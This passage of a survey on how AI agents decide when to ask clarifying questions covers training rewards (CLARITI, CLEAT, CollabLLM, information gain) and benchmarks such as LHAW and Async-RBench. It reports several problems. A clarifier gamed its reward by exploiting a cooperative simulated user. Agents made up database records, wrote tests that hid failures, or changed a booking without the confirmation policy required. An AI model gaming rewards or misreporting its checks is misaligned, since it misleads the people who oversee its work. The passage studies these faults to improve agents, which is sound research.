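> A. New York time, so a sale at 11 p.m. on Monday in Los Angeles counts towards Tuesday
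>
> B. Each shop's local time, so the same sale counts towards Monday
>
> C. Another rule
>
> If you don't reply, I'll use New York time for the draft. I won't e-mail it to the managers until you confirm.

An agent can limit each question to one decision and still send several questions together. For example, it can number the questions about the clock and refunds so that the user can answer each with a letter. It should hold back any question that another answer might make unnecessary, such as which day a refund belongs to.

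Option C is important because the agent's list may omit the right answer. KnowNo included a similar option for the same reason. The agent can also replace the example sale with real figures, such as last Monday's total under each rule. If the totals are the same for every day in the records, the agent can probably ask later.

A default lets the user agree with one word and tells them what will happen if they are away. It may also lead a busy user to accept a bad choice, so the agent should offer a default only when it has some reason to choose that option and can undo the result. If the agent asks whether to delete the only copy of the sales records, the default should be to keep them.

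These rules have uneven support. The evidence for asking about behaviour comes from Vijayvargiya and colleagues, who used a language model to simulate the user. *Curiosity by Design* gives some support for specific questions, from a small study with people. For each of 100 vague programming requests, undergraduate research assistants compared a set of clarifying questions from a model trained to write them with a set from a baseline model. They preferred the trained model's questions in 68% of cases for how precisely they targeted the missing detail, and in 53% for how easily someone could use them to rewrite the request. The paper describes the effects as small to medium in one paragraph and large in another, so their size is uncertain.

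The assistants had not written the requests and did not have to answer the questions, so the study can't show how much effort answering a question takes. In a second comparison, ten assistants judged 50 pairs of conversations, each pair with one conversation that included a clarifying question and one that didn't. They found the answer given after clarification more correct in 66% of the pairs. A language model had supplied the replies. The result supports asking about vague requests, but it doesn't support any particular wording of the question.

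An example in the same paper shows the risk of combining decisions. The assistant asks what data a function should return and what should happen if fetching the data fails. The user answers only the first question. The assistant then treats the user's request as clear and writes code that returns an error message on failure, a choice the user never made. If the questions were numbered separately, the assistant could see that one was still open and either ask again or report its choice.

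The advice to offer options, explain their effects and give a default rests on reasoning, not on a comparison of wordings. Fang and colleagues built a Claude Code plugin that shows developers each unresolved choice with its alternatives, but they leave measuring its effect on developers' effort to future work.

### Revising the work when the answer arrives

Suppose the agent has written a draft using New York time, and the user replies that each shop should use its own local time. The agent has to change the parts of the draft that depended on New York time and leave the rest alone.

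1. **Check that the reply settles the question.** "Each shop's own clock" does. "Local time" might not, since it could mean the time at head office.
2. **Trace what depended on the old choice.** The agent starts with the steps that used the time-zone rule and follows their results. The rule assigned sales to days, the days determined the totals, and the totals went into a chart and a draft e-mail. If the agent matched duplicates by date, that step depended on the rule too.
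3. **Revise those parts from the original data.** The agent should recalculate the totals from the timestamps instead of moving amounts between finished totals. Patching finished work can add errors, like the rounding errors in the rescaled budget report.
4. **Keep the rest.** The copied records, the matched refunds and the page layout are still good. Redoing them wastes time and could break something.
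5. **Check again.** The 11 p.m. sale in Los Angeles should now fall on Monday. The total over all the records should not have changed, because the time zone only moves sales from one day to another. A different total would mean that the revision had lost or duplicated a sale.

The agent also has to update its tests. A test from the first draft may check for the Los Angeles sale on Tuesday, and an agent that tries to make every old test pass could reverse the correction. If the first draft has already gone to the managers, the agent should tell the user that they still have uncorrected copies.

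Qwen 3 Coder often failed at a simpler version of this. According to Vijayvargiya and colleagues, after the user told it where the relevant files were, it searched the project again and found the same locations. It seemed to follow a fixed routine for such issues whatever the user had told it. It solved 40.2% of issues when it had the locations and 47.6% when it didn't. The first group had only about 93 issues, so this difference could be due to chance, and the repeated searches are clearer evidence of the problem.

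Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 gained almost the same amount of information from their questions, yet Sonnet solved far more issues. The researchers also argue from this that using information matters as much as obtaining it, but a difference in coding ability is a simpler explanation. Both models recovered a similar share of the performance they had with the full issue, which suggests that Haiku used the answers about as well but was a weaker programmer.

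### How well agents handle late results

*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested the full sequence of changing some work, keeping the rest and checking again. The late information comes from other agents, not users. A main agent hands parts of a task to subagents, and their results arrive while it keeps working. The researchers ran nine agents three times on each of the 200 tasks.

Each task has one late result that counts towards the score, along with a hidden list of requirements for the response. The list covers what the agent must change, what it must preserve, what it must not do and what it must check again. It also specifies how the work should look at the end. If *P* is the average score on the requirements that apply to the response and *Q* is the score for the final state, the score for the run is

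100 × (*P* + *Q*) / 2.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra had to add late requirements on speed and memory to a research proposal. It added them (1 point) and preserved the original goals (1 point), but never properly checked the revision (0 points). No forbidden change applied to this task, so *P* was 2/3. The final proposal met the requirements, so *Q* was 1 and the score was 83.3. Testing only the finished proposal would not have shown the missing check.

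Average scores ranged from 19.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 45.1 for Claude Sonnet 5. Recovery programs written for each task scored between 96.4 and 98.8, so the tasks were possible. The table pairs four of the benchmark's eight situations with similar ones that could arise when a user replies.

| Late result | Average score | Similar case in the sales report |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable result arrives after the agent has finished related work | 29.1 | The user names the time zone after the agent has added up the totals |
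| An old result arrives after a newer one | 40.2 | The user's earlier reply appears after a later correction |
| The same result arrives twice | 8.6 | The user answers once in the chat and again by e-mail |
| The result affects more of the work than the agent had planned for | 57.5 | The user's rule applies to every shop, not only New York |

The low score for repeated results suggests that agents often redo or disturb work they should leave alone, but this evidence is not conclusive because the situations use different tasks. A run also scored zero if the main agent finished before the late result reached it, so the averages combine poor responses with runs that stopped too soon.

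Telling the agent to rebuild its whole remaining plan after every result raised the scores of the three agents tested by only 2.6 to 3.5 points and required 7.5% to 10.2% more model calls. Zeng and colleagues did not record whether the agents rebuilt their plans. An instruction to list which work a result affects and which it doesn't would be closer to what the benchmark rewards, but they did not test one.

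Unreliable verification was the most common problem in a sample of 106 runs. For example, one agent wrote a test that printed a message when something failed but did not report the failure to the program running it.

All nine agents also completed fewer tasks when results arrived one by one (26.0% on average) than when they arrived together at the end (29.7%). The agents were free to do work that depended on the missing results, so this difference doesn't show that an agent should stop work until the user replies. In one task, two agents started to recover a damaged database before any report had arrived and then made up records from assumptions. In another, an agent finished the job while a subagent still held a required file. Neither mistake would have happened if the agents had done only independent work and kept the task open until the results came in.

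The scores are probably a poor guide to how often agents would mishandle a user's reply. A subagent's report may be wrong or out of date, and it may not indicate that earlier work is now invalid. A reply to a specific question is much easier to recognise as authoritative and to connect to the work it affects. But a user may answer vaguely or change their mind, which these tasks do not cover.

### Reporting an assumption when no answer comes

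If the user never replies and the agent finishes on an assumption, it has to report that assumption clearly enough for the user to correct it. "I made reasonable assumptions about dates" does not help, because the user can't tell what to check. A better note, with invented figures, would be:

> I asked which time zone to use for sale dates and did not get a reply. These totals use New York time, because last year's report did. If each shop should use its local time, 41 sales from last month would move to a different day. You can change this with the "business day" setting and run the report again. I have not emailed the report to the managers.

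In the note, the agent states its choice, the reason for it, its effect on the result, how to change it, and which step is still waiting. The reason matters because the user may know something that undermines it, for instance that the company opened its Los Angeles shop after last year's report. The agent should not describe the user's silence as agreement, even if the harness reports a timed-out question as skipped.

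The agent should put the note before the results in its message and a shorter version in the report itself, because a manager who receives a forwarded spreadsheet never sees the conversation with the agent. The shorter version can be a line under the title, such as "Days follow New York time (not confirmed)".

An agent makes too many choices to report them all in this way. The plugin from Fang and colleagues listed between six and seven decisions per small coding task on average, and users can miss the one that matters in a long list. The agent should start with the choices that would change the result or be hard to reverse. For a company with shops on both coasts, it should list the time zone at the top and put the font at the end or leave it out.

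If the user answers after the agent has delivered the report, the agent can treat the answer as a correction and follow the same five steps. It should then replace "not confirmed" with the confirmed rule, so that the next agent to work on the report doesn't ask again.

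## Training models to judge when to ask

Prompts alone don't reliably teach a model when to ask. In *Ambig-SWE*, Qwen 3 Coder never asked about an incomplete bug report under any of three prompts, and GPT-5.4 repeated its questions when Dutta and colleagues told it to ask about ambiguity. Developers can also train the model by rewarding good decisions about when to ask. A question doesn't complete any part of the task by itself, so they need a way to score it.

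### Why ordinary training favours guessing

After a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, developers usually train it on preferences. A person, or another model used in a person's place, compares two replies to the same message, and training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. If one reply is a finished sales report and the other is a question about time zones, the rater may favor the report because the question has not produced anything yet, even though the report might use the wrong time zone.

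Coding agents also learn from tasks in which they work on a copy of a project and earn a reward if automatic tests pass at the end. If no user is present, asking a question uses up a step and can't raise the reward, whereas a guess is sometimes right.

Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven. Shaikh and colleagues reported in 2024, in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, that language models check their understanding less often than people do, and that training on current preference data made these checks rarer. This is good evidence that preference data contributes to guessing, but it doesn't show which feature of the data causes it. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, say only that models "possibly" ask less because each label covers a single reply, and so leaves out the benefit of having a question answered.

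The explanation about coding rewards has less support. *Ask or Assume?* argues that developers largely optimise current agents to work alone, and Qwen 3 Coder's behaviour fits that claim. But neither *Ask or Assume?* nor *Ambig-SWE* trained one coding model with a user and another without to compare how often they guess.

Adding a simulated user to training may not be enough either to teach a model when to ask. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, trained a small Qwen3 model in settings where a simulated user could answer its questions, but rewarded it only for task results. Its score on travel planning rose from 26.7% to 42.3%. It barely improved, from 65.7% to 66.1%, on a test of whether it asked about incomplete instructions and went ahead with complete ones.

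### Judging a question by what follows

Asking a question can score lower than guessing on the first turn but higher over two turns, as an example with invented ratings shows. Suppose that 60% of users want the sales report in New York time and 40% want it in each shop's local time. Users rate a correct report 10 and a wrong one 0. They rate a question 3, because it is sensible but leaves them without a report.

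If the conversation continues, a user who answered the question gets the right report and rates the whole exchange 9 because of the small effort of answering. A user who first received the wrong report can correct it, but rates the exchange 6 because they had to spot the mistake.

| What the agent does | User wants New York time (60%) | User wants each shop's clock (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
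| Sends a New York report, rated after one turn | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Asks, rated after one turn | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Sends a New York report, rated after two turns | 10 | 6 | 8.4 |
| Asks, rated after two turns | 9 | 9 | 9.0 |

The model would learn to guess if it were trained on ratings after one turn, and to ask if it were trained on ratings after two. But even after two turns, guessing would score higher than asking if more than 75% of users wanted New York time. At 80%, for example, the guess would average 9.2. At exactly 75%, the two would score the same.

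In 2024, Zhang, Knox and Choi turned this idea into a training method in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. They used factual questions to which annotators had given different answers.

1. The model writes several possible replies to a question. Some are answers and some are clarifying questions.
2. For each clarifying question, a simulated user replies once for every reading that an annotator had in mind.
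3. The model answers again with each reply in view, and the method compares each answer with the one that annotator expected.
4. A clarifying question gets credit for the answers it led to. A direct answer gets credit for how well it already serves the same annotators.
5. The method labels the better reply as preferred, and the model trains on these pairs.

Compared with labels based on a single reply, this improved the match with the annotators' answers by about 5% and the accuracy of the model's decisions about whether to ask by about 3%. The researchers described the link between single-reply labels and guessing as speculation. Their experiment shows that changing the labels changes how a model behaves, but it can't show why any particular commercial model guesses.

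*CollabLLM*, by Wu, Galley and colleagues in 2025, scores replies by their effects further into the conversation and covers longer tasks, such as writing a document together. For each candidate reply, the method generates several continuations of the conversation with a simulated user who has a goal. It scores each continuation for the quality of the result and how well the model engaged the user, then subtracts a penalty for length. The average score becomes the reward for the original reply. In a study with 201 people, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. Testing with people is an important advantage over the information-gain reward, CLARITI and CLEAT, described below, which researchers tested only with simulated users.

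### Paying for information about the user's goal

Simulating a whole conversation for every reply takes a lot of computation. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, score a question by how much its answer reveals about what the user wants. They train a small model, the clarifier, to work beside an agent that handles customer service for a shop or an airline. After each of the agent's tool calls, the clarifier reads the conversation and either asks the user one question or asks nothing.

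The reward is

*R* = (1/*L*) × [log *P*(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log *P*(*G* | *x*)].

*G* is the user's true goal, written as *L* tokens, and *x* is the conversation so far. *Q* is the question and *A* is the user's answer. *P* is the probability the clarifier itself assigns to the goal's tokens. The first term measures how well the clarifier can predict the goal after the exchange, and the second measures how well it could before. Dividing by *L* makes rewards comparable between long and short goals. If the clarifier doesn't ask a question, its prediction doesn't change and the reward is 0.

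In one example, a customer wants to exchange black size 6 trainers for grey leather ones in size 10, using a gift card. Before any question, the average log probability of a token in the goal is −3.26. If the model asks the customer to confirm the grey leather pair, the customer repeats what they have already said, the average falls to −3.32, and the reward is −0.05. If the model asks how they want to pay, the answer contains the gift card number. The average then rises to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65, making each token of the goal about 1.9 times as probable on average.

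The clarifier is trained by reinforcement learning on 2,676 decision points from the retail tasks. At each point, it writes several candidate questions, and a simulated user answers each one. Each candidate receives a reward, and training makes the clarifier more likely to ask the questions that score above the group's average. Nobody has to write example questions, but the method requires every user's true goal, which a company would not have for its real customers.

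The table shows how a Qwen3-8B agent did with different clarifiers on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. All the trained clarifiers started from the same 1.7-billion-parameter model, and their training included only retail tasks.

| Clarifier | Retail tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Average | Clarifications per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 14.9% | 4.2 |
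| Trained on a judging model's opinion of each question | 18.3% | 8.0% | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained on the first term of the reward only | 15.6% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 1.3 |

The scores are low mostly because the agent is weak. Even when given the user's full requirements at the start, it completed only 18% of tasks on average, so no clarifier could have added much. Deng and colleagues therefore also tested the clarifier with four stronger or different agents. Across all five agents, the clarifier raised the average from 23.6% to 27.3%. A larger untrained clarifier, Qwen3-8B, averaged 23.0%.

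These gains are small in absolute terms. On the airline tasks, three percentage points is one or two tasks out of 50. The drop in questions is more convincing. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, the trained clarifier and the untrained Qwen3-8B did about equally well (39.7% and 39.6%), but the trained one asked 0.7 questions per task, compared with 2.7 for the untrained one.

The version in the fourth row of the table leaves out a term that is the same for every candidate at a given decision point. Training uses only the differences between candidates, so leaving out the term should make no difference unless the two versions scored silence differently. Chance or some other detail of the training may explain part of the five-point gap between them, so the comparison is weak evidence for the formula.

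The clarifier also asks questions only after a tool call, which can be too late. In one airline task, the user wanted a better cabin for "up to $600". The agent bought the upgrade, and the clarifier then asked whether the limit applied to the upgrade or to the whole trip. The price was acceptable, but the agent had changed the booking without the confirmation that the airline's policy required.

*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) does not require a known goal. It has several models answer the same request, labels the request as needing a question if the answers differ enough in meaning, and trains a single model on the questions that most reduce the disagreement. A reasoning model also checks whether the request itself looks complete, which might catch some gaps that all the models fill with the same default.

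### Paying for the details that matter in software repairs

The answer to a clarifying question can reveal a lot about a request without helping to fulfil it. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) first measured which missing details affect software repairs, then trained a model, CLARITI, by rewarding questions about those details. CLARITI asks all its questions before a separate coding agent starts work.

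Researchers began with 112 real bug reports that experts had marked as badly underspecified, and sorted the missing information into six categories. They then removed one to three of these categories of information at a time from other reports and gave 700 shortened versions to a coding agent. Its success rate fell from 43.8% with the full reports to 23.7% with the shortened ones.

To divide this drop among the categories, they trained simple statistical models to predict success from the categories a report contained. They then calculated each category's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each contributor adds to a joint result. Here, it is the average change in the prediction when a category is added, taken over all the orders in which the categories could be added.

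| Category | Example | Weight in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Error information | The error message or the wrong output | 0.340 |
| Implementation details | Which function to change, and how | 0.184 |
| Version and environment | The version of Python | 0.163 |
| Reproduction steps | The command that triggers the fault | 0.143 |
| Expected behaviour | What the function should return | 0.105 |
| External references | The content of a linked page | 0.065 |

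The order is only a rough guide, as the researchers acknowledge, because the uncertainty ranges overlap. The Shapley values also cover only one agent, Seed OSS 36B, and measure how strongly each category is associated with success but not the direction of the effect. In the paper's table, 65% of reports lacked error information and 33% lacked expected behaviour, but the text swaps the two figures.

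The reward also has to favour questions that the user can answer. The researchers count a question as answerable if the full report contains the answer and the shortened one does not.

The reward for a set of questions is the average of four scores:

*R* = ¼ × (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + *r*₄).

- *r*₁ is the share of questions that the shortened report doesn't already answer.
- *r*₂ is the share that are not near-copies of each other or of recent questions about other reports.
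- *r*₃ is the share that the user can answer.
- *r*₄ is the average weight of the categories that the questions ask about.

The later scores depend on the earlier ones. For example, if more than half of the questions in a set fail the first check, the set gets no credit for the later ones. Without this rule, the model could earn a high score for answerability by asking for information already in the report.

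The reward uses the category weights as a proxy for whether the agent fixes the bug, because running a coding agent for up to 30 steps after every candidate set of questions would take too much computation.

CLARITI is a version of Qwen3-8B trained first to imitate 3,000 examples of reports paired with suitable questions (supervised fine-tuning), and then by reinforcement learning on 1,000 other reports. The training reports came from different software projects than the test reports. The table shows how many of 250 shortened reports the coding agent resolved after GPT-5, simulating the user, answered the questions.

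| Source of the questions | Issues resolved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI after imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the category weights | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full report, no questions | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is three issues and could easily be chance, but matching GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions is a good result for a model of this size. The category weights seem to have worked as intended, because 26.4% of CLARITI's questions asked about error information, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's. For a report about stray spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots of the right and wrong output. GPT-5 asked whether the spaces were explicit or came from "TeX glue", an internal detail of the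 typesetting program that few bug reporters would know.

In the version without the answerability score, the success rate fell by 12.4 points, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%. GPT-5 nano had almost the same share, 33.9%, and reached a success rate of 29.6%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions actively harm the agent, but something else about that version's questions must have been worse.

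The reward also gives no extra credit for a second good question, because each part is an average over the questions asked. A second question about a less important category even lowers the total. A model that maximised this reward could therefore ask for the error message and stop, even if the report also lacked the expected behaviour. CLARITI still asks three questions on average, so training has not made it stop at one.

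The experiment shows that CLARITI can choose what to ask about. Every report in the test was incomplete, so the experiment did not test whether CLARITI would refrain from asking questions when a report is complete.

### Comparing a question with going ahead

CLEAT, a method from Huang and colleagues, trains models to decide whether to ask. It is based on the observation that a question can precede a success without having caused it. If an agent completes 90% of its tasks after asking about a detail and would have completed 88% anyway, the question should be credited with a gain of two percentage points.

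Rewarding an agent for the information it gains about the user's goal can favour the wrong question in a similar way. Suppose a user is thinking of the results of a coin toss and a die roll, and the agent only has to name the coin's result. The reward would favour asking about the die, which reveals 2.58 bits of information, over asking about the coin, which reveals 1 bit. But the agent would still have only a 50% chance of success after asking about the die, while asking about the coin would make success certain.

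CLEAT therefore measures what it calls the residual query value:

*g*(*h*, *z*) = *Q*(*h*, *z*) − *V*(*h*).

Here *h* is the conversation so far and *z* is a missing detail, such as a travel date. *Q* is the expected result if the agent asks about *z* and then continues. *V* is the expected result if it continues in its usual way, which may include asking questions of its own. The value of asking depends on the agent, because an answer is worth nothing to an agent that ignores it. EVPI, the measure from decision theory, instead assumes that whoever gets the answer will make the best use of it.

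During training, the method estimates this value by running the same task several times, typically five, from the same point and with the same hidden user goal. In two runs, the agent continues without asking. In two others, it first asks about a detail that looks promising, and in the last it first asks about a different detail.

For the sales report, suppose a successful run scores 1 and a failed run scores 0. The two runs without an added question score 1 and 0, averaging 0.5. Both runs that begin with the time-zone question succeed, so the estimated value of that question is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The single run that begins with a question about the colour of the page fails, which gives an estimate of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, although the question probably did not cause the failure. Estimates from one or two runs are very noisy and become useful only when the method averages over many similar cases.

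A small network called the controller learns from these runs to predict the value of asking about each detail. The agent's own model learns from how each run's score compares with the average of the runs that simply continued, so it gets better at choosing questions, using the answers and managing without them. CLEAT tests promising questions more often, so it also corrects for this to keep them from counting more than they should.

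How much an agent gains from asking changes as it improves. It gains more once it learns to use indirect answers, and less once it learns to find the answer by itself, so CLEAT keeps measuring the gain during training. When the researchers stopped updating the controller during training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six tests.

In use, another model lists up to six missing details. The controller picks the one with the highest predicted value and asks about it if that value is above zero. It decides again after each answer. Once no question has a positive predicted value, the agent continues without the controller and may still ask its own questions.

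The training tasks came from four existing benchmarks that cover travel planning, guessing games, customer service, and requests with missing or false information. The researchers used Qwen3-4B and compared CLEAT with 13 other approaches in their main experiment. CLEAT had the highest average in all ten tests. Its lead was large in some, such as travel planning (63.7% against 50.5%), but in others, such as telephone support (24.9% against 24.2%), it was well within the variation between training runs.

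The most relevant test is IN3, a set of instructions, some vague and some complete. Judgement accuracy is the share of all instructions on which the model chose correctly, by asking about a vague one or going ahead with a complete one. Recovery is the share of missing details that the model obtained, weighted by importance.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Judgement accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 54.3% |
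| Reward for results only | 66.1% | 53.7% |
| Information gain | 66.7% | 53.7% |
| CollabLLM | 67.9% | 56.4% |
| Reward for results, with CLEAT's list of details to ask about | 70.0% | 58.5% |
| Imitation of demonstrations | 77.5% | 63.2% |
| CLEAT without guided choice of runs | 79.0% | 64.5% |
| CLEAT | 83.95% | 67.6% |

The information-gain and CollabLLM rows show results for the CLEAT researchers' own adaptations of those methods, which may be weaker than the originals. Imitation did much better than either, which suggests that good demonstrations are a strong alternative to a complicated reward.

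CLEAT asked about 85.6% of the vague instructions. A model that asked about everything would score 100% on this measure, because it leaves out the complete instructions. CLEAT's judgement accuracy, which covers both kinds, was 83.95%. Because this is lower than 85.6%, CLEAT must have scored below 83.95% on the complete instructions, which means it asked needlessly about more than 16% of them. This could annoy people who write careful instructions.

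CLEAT often did not ask about everything it was missing. On a test with missing information, it resolved every missing point in only 34.9% of tasks, though it answered 48.4% correctly. Both results were the best among the methods.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy likewise separate the decision to ask from the writing of the question. In their method, BACE, a fixed model writes one question and one answer about an item in a shop, and a small trained model chooses which to send. A correct answer adds 1 point, a wrong one subtracts 1, and each question subtracts 0.1. If two jackets are equally likely to be the right one, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking a question that identifies the right one and then answering correctly scores 0.9. They report that BACE chose the right number of questions more consistently than standard reinforcement learning.

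### Rewards that teach bad questions

A model can raise its reward by learning the habits of the simulated user. Deng and colleagues saw this in early experiments. Their simulated user was cooperative, and when asked "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" it revealed the next part of its hidden goal. The model being trained soon asked little else. This earned high rewards but failed on harder tasks that called for specific questions, and a real customer would have found the conversation maddening.

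In training, the researchers replaced the cooperative user with a stricter one. If the clarifier asks something vague, the strict user replies "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", which adds nothing to the reward. The trained clarifier still did well when tested with the cooperative user, so it had not learned to suit only the strict one, although both users were language models rather than people.

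CLARITI had a similar problem after the imitation stage. It often asked for information already in the bug report and reused the same general questions for different bugs. The first two parts of its reward directly target these two faults. Different models judged the questions in training and in testing, which makes it less likely that CLARITI succeeded by exploiting one judge's quirks.

CLEAT has less protection against learning questions that work only on its simulated user, because the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, played the user in both training and testing. A question that doesn't help earns no credit on average, since the comparison runs do as well without it. But if the simulated user responds unusually well to a certain kind of question, those questions improve the results in the experiment, and CLEAT will learn to ask them. Whether they would help a person depends on how closely the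 simulated user resembles one, which developers have to test separately.

Over-asking is a different problem, because a perfectly good question can still be a nuisance. The methods discourage it in different ways:

- Zhang, Knox and Choi let a direct answer win when it serves users as well as a question would.
- CollabLLM subtracts a penalty for long conversations.
- BACE charges a fixed price for each question.
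- The information-gain reward gives silence a score of 0, and an irrelevant exchange tends to score below that because it makes the goal harder to predict.
- CLARITI's averages fall when the model adds weak questions.
- CLEAT gives a question no credit if the agent would have done equally well without it.

Only CollabLLM and BACE always penalize the agent for taking up the user's time. The information-gain reward rewards any useful answer, however small the benefit. CLEAT subtracts a penalty for asking if the benchmark specifies one. Otherwise, a question lowers the reward only if it uses up a turn that the agent needs, so CLEAT's controller would ask a question estimated to raise the chance of success by just a tenth of a percentage point. A developer could fix this by adding a penalty for questions to the reward during training, and the zero threshold would then take it into account.

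Too many questions can lower an agent's success rate as well as burden the user. When Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of clarifications, the average success rate rose from about 15% with none allowed to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell at higher limits. They suggest that long exchanges distract the agent from the details that matter.

### Rewards and independent work

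None of these methods explicitly rewards an agent for finishing independent work before it asks or while it waits. CLARITI asks everything before the work begins. CLAIM and BACE choose between asking a question and answering, so there is no other work to do. The information-gain clarifier asks only after the agent has acted, but its reward is the same whether that action was useful preparation or a premature purchase.

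CollabLLM and CLEAT could encourage some of this behaviour indirectly, because both reward the eventual result. In CollabLLM, a reply with a partial draft and a question might lead to a better document than the question alone. In one pair of runs from CLEAT, the task was to write a script that calculates an average from a table of data. The original model's script always used the first column, while the trained model's script left the choice open by letting the user name the column. This is the same technique as keeping the time zone in a setting, though a single selected example can't show that training caused the difference.

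Neither method rewards the agent for working while it waits, because the simulated user replies at once. To reward this, training would need delayed replies and a penalty for time, like the points Alice lost for each minute she waited for her pie. Without that penalty, making the crust before Alice came home would have scored the same as waiting for her, because she would have got the right pie either way. The delay would also have to vary, or the agent might learn a schedule that works for only one delay.

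## Testing an agent's judgement about asking

An agent's success rate can't show whether it asks at the right times, because an agent that guesses correctly scores the same as one that asks a good question. Testing this judgement requires tasks with known gaps, someone to answer the agent's questions, and a score that counts both needless questions and questions the agent should have asked but didn't. Benchmark designers score questions very differently, so the same behaviour can raise an agent's score on one test and lower it on another.

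### Removing details from complete tasks

LHAW is a good example of how to build such a test. Pu and colleagues start with complete tasks on which agents can make good progress, because otherwise a failure on the shortened version would be weak evidence that the missing detail mattered. They then work in three stages.

1. A language model splits the instruction into separate details. It rates how much the task depends on each one (criticality) and how easily an agent could infer it (guessability), using 0, 0.5 or 1 for both.
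2. The system ranks the details by criticality × (1 − guessability) and removes one or two of them.
3. Agents attempt each shortened task several times, and the results show whether the gap is outcome-critical, divergent or benign.

In the sales report, the time zone might get 1 for criticality and 0.5 for guessability, which gives it a priority of 0.5. The font would get a priority of 0. The third stage is necessary because these ratings are only predictions. Among 233 shortened office tasks, 15 gaps turned out to be benign even though a model had helped to choose them.

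The finished benchmark has 285 shortened tasks from three sources.

| Source | Outcome-critical | Divergent | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| TheAgentCompany | 40 | 30 | 15 | 85 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 31 | 34 | 35 | 100 |
| Total | 121 | 94 | 70 | 285 |

The researchers chose this mix, so the table doesn't show how often a missing detail ruins a task in ordinary use. They included the benign cases to catch agents that ask unnecessary questions.

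The "outcome-critical" label is least reliable for TheAgentCompany. Even with full instructions, the best model completed only 9 of the 13 original tasks. A task that agents always fail can get this label no matter which detail the researchers remove.

### How models used their questions

Pu and colleagues ran each shortened task with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user. The table shows how often models used the tool and their pass@3 in both conditions.

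| Source | Model | Runs with a question | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |

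Sonnet asked in most runs on one set of tasks and hardly ever on another, so a single asking rate describes a model poorly. GPT-5.2 gained the most on software repairs, where the other two models seldom or never asked.

Pu and colleagues also divide each model's gain by the number of questions it asked. On MCP-Atlas, Sonnet gained 0.17 percentage points per question and GPT-5.2 gained 0.07. GPT-5.2's lower average doesn't necessarily mean it wasted questions, because a model can raise its average by asking only the most obvious ones. A developer needs to know whether the additional questions were worth asking.

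Another of their experiments comes closer to answering that. They told Sonnet either that the user was a busy executive or that the user was present and waiting to answer. It asked 124 questions in 300 runs for the executive and 266 for the waiting user. The tool raised its average score for partial progress by 16.7 points in the first case and 25.6 in the second. The 142 extra questions therefore added 8.9 points, which may or may not be worth the interruptions, depending on the user. Sonnet also adjusted sensibly to the kind of gap, asking 0.99 questions per run about outcome-critical gaps for the waiting user and 0.22 about benign ones for the executive.

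A language model then looked for faults in the runs that included a question. One run could have several faults.

| Model | Poor question | Over-asking | Misread answer | Under-asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 38% | 30% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77% | 22% | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63% | 15% | 13% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52% | 12% | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45% | 8% | 8% | 31% |

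The most common fault was combining several questions into one, which matters less if the agent numbers them. GPT-5.2's high rates may also partly reflect how many questions it asked, since asking more gives it more chances to make a mistake.

The under-asking rate was 48% in failed runs, compared with 26% overall. Missing questions probably caused some of those failures, but a judge that sees a run fail may also be more likely to criticize its questions.

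### Two agents that ask equally often

The asking rate alone is not enough to judge whether an agent asks at the right times. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, of which 50 have complete instructions and 50 lack one important detail. Agents A and B each ask questions in 40 of the tasks, one per task. Agent A asks in 36 of the incomplete tasks and 4 of the complete ones, while Agent B asks in 20 of each kind.

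Agent A needed to ask 36 of its 40 questions, for a precision of 90%, and asked about 36 of the 50 gaps, for a recall of 72%. Its F1 is therefore

2 × 0.90 × 0.72 / (0.90 + 0.72) = 80%.

For Agent B, precision is 50%, recall is 40% and F1 is 44%.

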